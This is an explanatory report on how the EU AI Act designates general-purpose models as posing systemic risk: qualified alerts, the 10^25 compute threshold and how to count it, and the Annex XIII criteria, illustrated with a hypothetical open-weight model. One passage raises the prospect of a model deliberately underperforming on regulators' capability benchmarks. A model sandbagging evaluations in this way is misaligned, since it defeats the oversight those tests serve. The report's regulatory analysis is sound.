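# How a Qualified Alert Can Lead the EU to Designate an AI Model as a Systemic Risk

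## The EU's systemic-risk rules and where alerts fit

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants, and are stricter for more dangerous uses. Chapter V instead covers the large, versatile models on which companies build chatbots, coding assistants and other products. All providers of these models have some basic duties, and those whose models pose what the Act calls "systemic risk" must do considerably more.

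The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the final decision on which models fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk, subject to review by the courts. The usual indicator is the amount of computation used in training. But the Commission can also designate a model individually, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so by sending a formal warning called a qualified alert.

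### Two tiers of duties

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, part of its online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become a component of many different products. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A chatbot is a system, and Chapter V regulates the model that writes its replies.

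A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market, whether or not they charge for it. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the rules apply to providers wherever they are based.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the basic duties. The provider must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the authorities when they ask. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the content it used for training, and cooperate with the authorities.

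An open-source provider is exempt from both documentation duties if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's behaviour) and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The provider must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a change of status adds more duties for an open-source provider than for a closed one.

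Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, all of which appear in a law firm's one-page chart, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- monitor, report and address serious incidents;
- keep up an adequate level of cybersecurity.

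Article 55's wording is somewhat more demanding than the chart. Evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and the risk assessment must cover risks "at Union level" and their sources, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Article 3 defines a "serious incident" as an event that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

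Model M is a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Its developer published its weights under an open-source licence that meets the conditions above. M has 40 billion active parameters (the weights used to process any one token) and 12,000 registered business users in the EU. While M lacks systemic-risk status, its provider must have a copyright policy, publish a training summary, and cooperate with the authorities, but has few other duties under Chapter V. If the Commission designates M, the provider must also produce both sets of documentation and take on all four Article 55 duties, even though other people already have copies of the weights.

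### What "systemic risk" means

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model and on each other's products. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of systemic risk, a risk that could bring down a whole system as a bank failure can, because it covers only general-purpose models. It is also wider, because the harm doesn't have to threaten a whole system.

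That definition depends on high-impact capabilities, which are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is relative to the best models at the time, so no fixed score or skill will always meet it. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be well behind it now.

The classification rule is looser than the definition. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those. The words "or an impact" matter for a model like M, which may be popular without being at the frontier. The Commission's questions and answers describe designation as a way to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones, and include the number of users among the criteria.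 A provider could reply that Article 3 ties systemic risk to capabilities, so wide use of a middling model does not count. The text supports both readings to some degree.

### The four bodies

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office does this work within the Commission, and under Article 3 any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. An alert to the AI Office therefore legally goes to the same institution that will decide whether to designate the model.

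The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It advises the Commission and helps coordinate national authorities. It has a small role in the alert procedure, because the Commission must inform the Board before using its powers but does not need the Board's consent.

Only the scientific panel can issue a qualified alert, and a majority of its members must support it. The panel's legal basis is Article 68, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details. The Commission selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Most of the current members are academics,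 according to the panel's page on the Commission's website, and they have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. The panel also advises on how to classify and evaluate models and helps national authorities with market surveillance.

These rules protect the panel from companies better than they protect it from the Commission, which picks the members, formally appoints the chair and supplies the secretariat. But members can start work on an alert without waiting for a request.

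The panel is separate from the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the Board, the Forum and the panel as the Act's three advisory bodies. The Forum includes companies and civil society and cannot issue alerts.

### Three ways to acquire the status

Ordinarily, the provider itself notifies the European Commission. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The provider can argue in the same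 notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, or ex officio, when it has received no notification from the provider. In some of these cases, the provider should have notified the Commission. In others, the duty to notify never applied, and the Commission assesses the model against the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include its capabilities and number of users.

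The European Commission can designate a model after a qualified alert using the same power and Annex XIII criteria as when it acts on its own initiative. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel may send an alert when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a point of contact at the provider. The Commission then "may" use its powers to assess the matter.

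M's provider will probably never notify the Commission, because the model's training compute is below the threshold and few companies would volunteer that their model matches the best in the world. M would then be classified as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it, which requires someone there to take an interest in the model.

An alert therefore doesn't expand the Commission's legal powers, since the Commission could designate M without one. The reason for having alerts is in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law where legislators explain their reasoning. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. The passage on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page is concerned that a model may qualify for the status without the Commission knowing, or that its provider may have failed to notify the Commission. Alerts should make the AI Office aware of such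 models, "in addition to" its own monitoring.

The legislators went a little further in the text on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, where they wrote that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", and that the panel should be able to ask the Commission to demand documents the panel needs from a provider. "Trigger" is a stronger word than the "may" in Article 90. Someone who wants the Commission to act on an alert can cite the recital, but the Commission can respond that the article is the binding text.

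### When the rules began to apply

The duties applied a year before most of the means of enforcing them. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Chapter V (the rules on general-purpose models) and Chapter VII (the AI Office, the Board and the panel) apply from 2 August 2025. Article 90 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so it applied from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, as did the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and order measures in Articles 91 to 93. The fines for providers of general-purpose models, in Article 101, also applied from that date.

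| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 30 March 2025 | The Commission's rules on the panel, including the alert procedure, enter into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces the panel's 60 members |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 90, the investigative powers and the fines begin to apply |

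Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

On 23 July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before it gained full powers in August 2026, and that it considered the AI Office able to act on them from August 2025. This seems at odds with Article 113, but there is a case for it. Articles 51 and 52, which mention designation following an alert, already applied, as did Article 68, and the detailed procedure had been in force since the spring. An alert in that year could have brought a model to the Commission's attention and perhaps supported a designation. However, Article 52 refers to alerts "pursuant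 to" Article 90, which did not yet apply, and a provider would surely have raised this in court. The Commission also could not have followed up with a compulsory request for information.

Nobody had to test the argument for most of the year because there was no panel. Applications to join the panel were open until 14 September 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. Ten of the twelve months had passed by then, so the plan that may have reassured people in the summer of 2025 covered only about two months in practice.

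### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend Articles 51, 52, 68 or 90, so the rules on designation and alerts are still those of 2024. It also did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

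Changes to two nearby articles matter a little. A new paragraph in Article 64 provides that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but without prejudice to the budget procedure, which weakens the requirement considerably. An amendment to Article 69 aligns the fees that member states may have to pay the panel's experts with the Commission's rates.

The amendments also add Article 75(2a), which lets a national authority ask the AI Office to assess an AI system under the Office's supervision if the authority suspects an infringement. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, tell the authority either that it intends to act or why it will not. The legislators did not use the same amendments to give the panel a right to a reasoned answer under Article 90.

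## The compute threshold and the models it misses

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic-risk status. The test for those capabilities must rest on suitable technical tools and methods, such as benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption. A model trained with less compute can still have systemic-risk status if its capabilities meet the test.

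In practice the compute threshold matters more than the capability test, because the Commission has not, as far as is publicly known, specified the tools and methodologies for applying the test. Alerts are most useful where the threshold misclassifies a model or the Commission doesn't know how much compute was used to train it.

### The duty to notify

The European Commission explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

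A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start long before the model is finished. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before they begin the large pre-training run, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission at that point. Otherwise, it must track its compute throughout the model's life in case later training takes the total over the threshold. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

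Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities, regardless of compute. Read literally, it covers a developer that matched the world's best models with 5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission takes a narrower view in a footnote to the guidelines. Until it adopts further criteria, the duty applies only when a developer reaches the threshold or makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This is practical, since a small company can add up its compute more easily than it can tell whether its model matches the best ones. But it means that nobody has to tell the Commission about a frontier-level model below the threshold.

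### Whether the threshold has moved

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It would do this by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law and that the European Parliament or the member states in the Council can block. In recital 111, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's site, the legislators called 10^25 an "initial threshold" and wrote that it should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also describes the number as where the Act "initially" draws the line.

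The compute threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, and no amendment since then is publicly known. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by MLex, reports that the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk. It was unclear whether that meant dropping the criteria for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. It also reported that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

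### How to count compute

A provider may use any method to estimate compute, provided that in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. It must also document its assumptions. The European Commission describes two methods in an annex to the guidelines.

The first is based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed used. One example in the annex is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, its training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, a training run would reach 10^25 operations after about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

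The second method is based on the model's architecture. The provider multiplies the number of passes made in training by the operations in each pass. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter processes every token, this simplifies to:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a dense model takes roughly 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training algorithm uses about four to compute the correction. Such a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the 10^25 threshold.

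In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters process each token, so the sensible value for P is the number of active parameters. Using the total would give a figure ten times too high for a model that activates a tenth of its parameters at a time.

Model M has 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations, or 36% of the threshold. It would cross the threshold only if its provider had used about 6.4 × 10^24 more on other computation that counts toward the total.

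The Commission's general rule is that all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, with several exceptions:

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
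| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the developers something | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer uses a model to generate 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold.

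The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. The compute used to update the model surely counts, because any compute that directly changes the parameters does. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since they resemble unpublished synthetic data. Training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count, and the Commission doesn't address the compute used to run that model. If a developer relies heavily on reinforcement learning, whether its model meets the threshold could depend on these details.

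Later changes by the same provider belong to the same model, so the compute used for them adds to its total. If M's provider used another 6.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train M further next year, it would have to notify the Commission, at least on the Commission's reading. A provider might object that recital 111 describes cumulative compute as compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment".

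If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute, which for M means more than 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and acknowledges that few modifications may meet it at present. If the original model has systemic-risk status, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too. M doesn't have that status, but a company that starts from M's weights has to include M's 3.6 × 10^24 in its own total. If it added 6.4 × 10^24, it would have to notify the Commission, and M's original provider would not.

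### Models over the line that nobody notified

The first gap occurs when a model exceeds the threshold but its provider doesn't notify the European Commission, perhaps because it miscounted the compute, didn't know about the rule or hoped to avoid it. The Commission can fine the provider as well as designate the model. According to the Commission, the provider's duties still date from when the model met the condition.

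An alert about such a model needs evidence of its compute. This evidence is easiest to get for open-weight models, since anyone can count the parameters and developers sometimes publish the number of training tokens. If a company released the 400-billion-parameter model above and reported its 15 trillion tokens, those two numbers would be enough. The resulting estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have to be more than three times too high for the model to be below the threshold. Evidence is much harder to get for closed models, because the developer may publish neither number.

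The panel also needs to know that the provider has not notified the Commission. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A model's absence from the list would suggest that its provider has not notified, but would not prove it, because the provider may have done so very recently.

The AI Office can now ask for the figures. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An alert could prompt it to send a request to a company it had overlooked.

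### Disputed counts

In the second gap, the provider has done the calculation and says its model is below the threshold, but outsiders doubt it. The permitted error of 30% makes such disputes hard to settle near the threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith could actually have used 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

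The rules on which compute counts leave more room for argument. A provider might leave out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. It might publish its synthetic data and then exclude the compute that produced it, which the rules seem to allow. Or it might have trained on the outputs of a competitor's closed model whose size it doesn't know, so it can only guess how much compute the outputs took.

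Successive modifications are another problem. Suppose four companies modify M in turn, each building on the previous version and adding 30% to the compute so far. The total would reach about 1.03 × 10^25, yet none of them would have passed the one-third mark that makes a company a provider. The Commission could respond that its one-third rule is only indicative, and that the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

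In all these cases, the panel lacks the provider's training logs. It can still show that a reported figure doesn't fit the published facts, or that the provider has left something out. But if the dispute is over whether training took 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the panel would do better to argue from what the model can do.

### Capable models under the line

A model trained with compute clearly below the threshold may also be capable enough for systemic-risk status. One reason is that as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability.

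In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability increases with compute when the training method stays the same. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms.

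This estimate is very uncertain. It ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year depending on which Llama family they used, and they were suspicious of the family that gave the highest numbers. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was about threefold a year.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, M's 3.6 × 10^24 operations would produce the capability that took 2.2 × 10^25 a year earlier and 1.3 × 10^26 two years earlier. At threefold, the figures would be 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25. So M may well be as capable as some older models that were over the threshold. That alone doesn't give it high-impact capabilities, because today's best models have benefited from the same improvements. To reach that level, M's developer would need to have been unusually efficient or had help from a stronger model.

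The gap is wider when frontier models use compute not far above the threshold. If the best model in the world took 2 × 10^25 operations, and the compute needed to match it fell sixfold a year, a competitor could match it from below the threshold in less than five months. It is debatable whether a model five months behind matches "the most advanced models", but the phrase is plural, so the Commission could reasonably read it to include the leading group.

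Help from a stronger model usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "parent". Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because the extra compute behind them would distort the relationship between compute and capability. Any effect of distillation is therefore additional to the sixfold estimate.

The Commission's counting rules leave out most of that extra compute as well. Suppose M's developer also owns the 400-billion-parameter model and uses it to generate one trillion tokens of private training data for M. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the data adds 8 × 10^23 operations to M's total. The 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model don't count toward that total. M would therefore total 4.4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, despite having learned from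 a model well above the threshold. The larger model would have to generate eight trillion tokens, more than half as many as in M's original training set, to bring M up to the threshold.

For a model below the compute threshold, the panel would have to show what the model can do or how widely people use it. The model's training compute would count against designation, and the Commission would have to rely on the other criteria in Annex XIII.

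### How reliable outside estimates are

An alert about a closed model will often have to rely on compute estimates that outside researchers piece together from clues such as the developer's chips, spending and prices. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations.

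*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply pointed out that the statement covers "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more.

In an earlier case, Anthropic contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model. Willison (2025) published the writer's correction on his blog that March.

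Anthropic knows the true figures, but it hasn't published a number for each model, and its statement covers only its own models. "Less than 10^26" also doesn't show that any Claude model is under the EU's threshold, because a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations fits that description and is four times over the threshold. The statement does more to weaken alerts about models near the threshold. If an outside estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 is twice the true figure, the model took 7.5 × 10^24 operations and the presumption doesn't apply. The provider could show this from its own records, and the panel would lose some credibility on its first alerts.

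Outside estimates are likely to be too low for open-weight models, whereas they may be too high for closed ones. An open-weight model's parameter count is exact, and the token count may come from the developer, so the formula gives a good figure for pre-training. But it leaves out the compute used for private synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so an outsider's estimate of 3.6 × 10^24 for M is closer to a minimum.

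The panel needs only "reason to suspect" before it sends an alert, and a careful compute estimate can provide that. The estimate should give a range and explain where each input came from. Evidence of the model's capabilities would also help, because it would still support the alert if the provider produced a lower number.

### Whether to keep a compute line

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, which gives the AI Office time to prepare. Benchmarks, by contrast, require an existing model. Compute is also easy to calculate and, as the European Commission notes, combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number.

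The alternatives also go out of date. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. A legal threshold based on one test score could be obsolete before the Commission finished adopting it. Compute still predicts capability reasonably well among models of the same period. By Ho and colleagues' central estimates, ten times the compute is equivalent to about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

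Large training runs may also gain more from new algorithms than small ones do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little, or even hurt, at small scale and become useful as compute grows. If so, developers with little compute will find it harder to catch up than an average rate of sixfold a year suggests. Davidson's post addresses a different question and its numbers are made up for illustration, so it is only a reason for caution about the average.

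The main objection to the 10^25 threshold is that it is fixed, while the standard it stands in for moves with the best models. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, so the threshold becomes too high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches this conclusion about arms-control-style agreements, whose monitors would have to watch ever more compute to detect the same capability. The threshold is also too low in another respect, because frontier models have grown so much that models far behind them now pass it. Providers of those models then have to notify and take on extra duties, or argue for an exemption, and the AI Office has to handle every case.

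Many people in the field now doubt that compute is the best measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who thinks much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers instead track pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. This would reflect better algorithms, which compute does not. But as Kaplan points out, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on it would miss whatever a model learns at that stage.

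Combining measures looks better than relying on any single one, and the Act already allows it. The Commission could keep a compute threshold for early warning and add capability benchmarks to catch efficient models, as recital 111 suggests, though it would have to update the benchmarks often. Until it adds them, designation is the only practical way to reach a strong model below the compute threshold.

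If the Commission changed only the number, raising it would remove the presumption of systemic risk from the tens of models that are passing 10^25 without being near the frontier. But at 10^26, going by Kaplan's figures, the presumption would also stop covering most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission would then have to establish their capabilities directly or designate them one by one.

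## The Annex XIII criteria for designating a model

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold. The model must have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities in point (a), and the Commission must judge this using the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | Who has the information | Can an outsider establish it? |
|---|---|---|
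| (a) Number of parameters | Developer | Yes for open-weight models, rarely for closed ones |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Developer | Only if the developer publishes it |
| (c) Training compute, or estimated cost, time or energy | Developer | Roughly |
| (d) Types of input and output | Public | Yes |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and tools | Anyone who can run the model | Yes |
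| (f) Market impact due to reach | Companies that host the model | Rarely |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Companies that host the model | Rarely |

### Equivalent to what?

Article 51(1)(b) is unclear about which models a designated model must match. The most advanced models set the standard for high-impact capabilities, so on a strict reading a designated model must be about as capable as the best. But the text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold", which means those of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Many of these models are now far from the frontier.

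Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was released in 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A new model that only matched it would meet the recital's test but fail the strict one. The Commission could argue that the recital is consistent with the article, since Article 51(2) presumes that models over the threshold have high-impact capabilities. A provider would reply that this presumption is rebuttable and that recitals aren't binding.

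The word "impact" is harder to interpret, because point (a) mentions only capabilities, so there is no stated impact to compare with. Recital 111 helps a little by describing a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which suggests that impact means the effect of wide use.

### Parameters, data and compute

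The number of parameters is a crude measure of a model's size. The Annex doesn't specify whether to count all parameters or only the active ones, and the two counts can differ greatly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Two models with the same count can also differ a lot in capability. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes an announcement by the Chinese developer Z.ai that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training".

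The second criterion is the "quality or size" of the training data, for example in tokens. Size is easy to state but less informative than it used to be, because developers now train small models on far more data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. Quality has no agreed unit. A model may learn more from a trillion tokens written by a stronger model than from several trillion from the open web, and an outsider usually can't tell how much of each the developer used.

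Compute appears again as the third criterion, although most candidates for individual designation will be below the threshold. If a low figure ruled out designation, the Commission could hardly ever use this route, so it makes more sense to treat compute as a matter of degree, with 9 × 10^24 operations counting for more than 5 × 10^23. The Annex also allows estimates of training cost, time and energy, which outsiders may be able to piece together. These estimates depend on prices and hardware, and a cheap training run on new chips may involve more computation than an expensive run on old ones.

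### Modalities

The fourth criterion covers a model's modalities, meaning the kinds of input it accepts and output it produces, such as text, images or sound. Providers advertise these, and anyone with access to the model can check them. The Annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, but the Commission appears not to have published any.

A list of modalities doesn't show how well a model handles them. The Annex gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant modality, presumably because a model that can design proteins or DNA could do serious harm without being very good at anything else. But a model that did only this might not be general-purpose, in which case Chapter V wouldn't apply to it. An ordinary text model can also write out a DNA sequence as a string of letters, so being limited to text doesn't always rule out this risk.

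### Benchmarks, autonomy and tools

The fifth criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations, which are the most direct evidence of capability. This includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use.

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The studies don't represent the Commission's position. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a way to combine several benchmark scores into one number.

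One proposal includes six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, hard science questions, mathematics, coding, software engineering and machine-learning engineering. Its worked example uses the first four benchmarks and 33 models. It applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best separates the models.

A model's overall score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, minus 5.25. The weights are 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (science), 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (coding).

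Each benchmark score is a fraction between 0 and 1. A regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high is considered to have high-impact capabilities. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, though the experts thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice by July 2025.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much the result depends on the reference model. It is an open-weight model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. It scored 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884 on the four benchmarks, or about 1.8 in total, which is well above GPT-4o but below OpenAI's o1-preview, at 2.79. Llama 3.1 405B scored only 0.52, despite using more than ten times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o as the reference, DeepSeek-V3 therefore qualifies on this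 measure and Llama 3.1 405B does not, even though only Llama is over the compute threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in stages to save money. Under their illustrative cut-offs, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded at the first stage, and one that scored below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 would be excluded at the next. If a benchmark costs more than about $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days to run, they suggest that the body choosing the benchmarks specify a smaller subset of its tasks. The scientific panel could therefore probably afford to run such tests itself.

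The method has serious weaknesses. The combined score explains only 69% of the variation between models. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The experts present the method as a proof of concept and recommend that the regulator update the benchmarks, thresholds and instructions every six months. They thought HumanEval might already be saturated in May 2025, so a version for the end of 2026 would need much harder tests.

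Providers could also make a model underperform on purpose. The experts respond that a bad score hurts a company's reputation, and that if the regulator gets a much better result using the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. Using the same method is easier for question-and-answer tests than for tests of autonomy, where the result depends heavily on the software around the model. The experts suggest giving every model at least a command line, a Python tool and a file editor.

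Access to tools is an odd criterion for an open-weight model, since users can connect it to whatever they like. For the number of tasks, the Commission could also use a method that Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose in the same collection. They score a model in several domains, such as logical reasoning, and combine the results into one measure of generality. They designed the method to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

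Outsiders already do this kind of testing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and concluded that it probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Under the strict reading of "equivalent", how far a model lags behind the best models is very important. Estimates of this lag for open-weight models range from about two to ten months, depending on what the researchers measure.

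On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared models on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first date when a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

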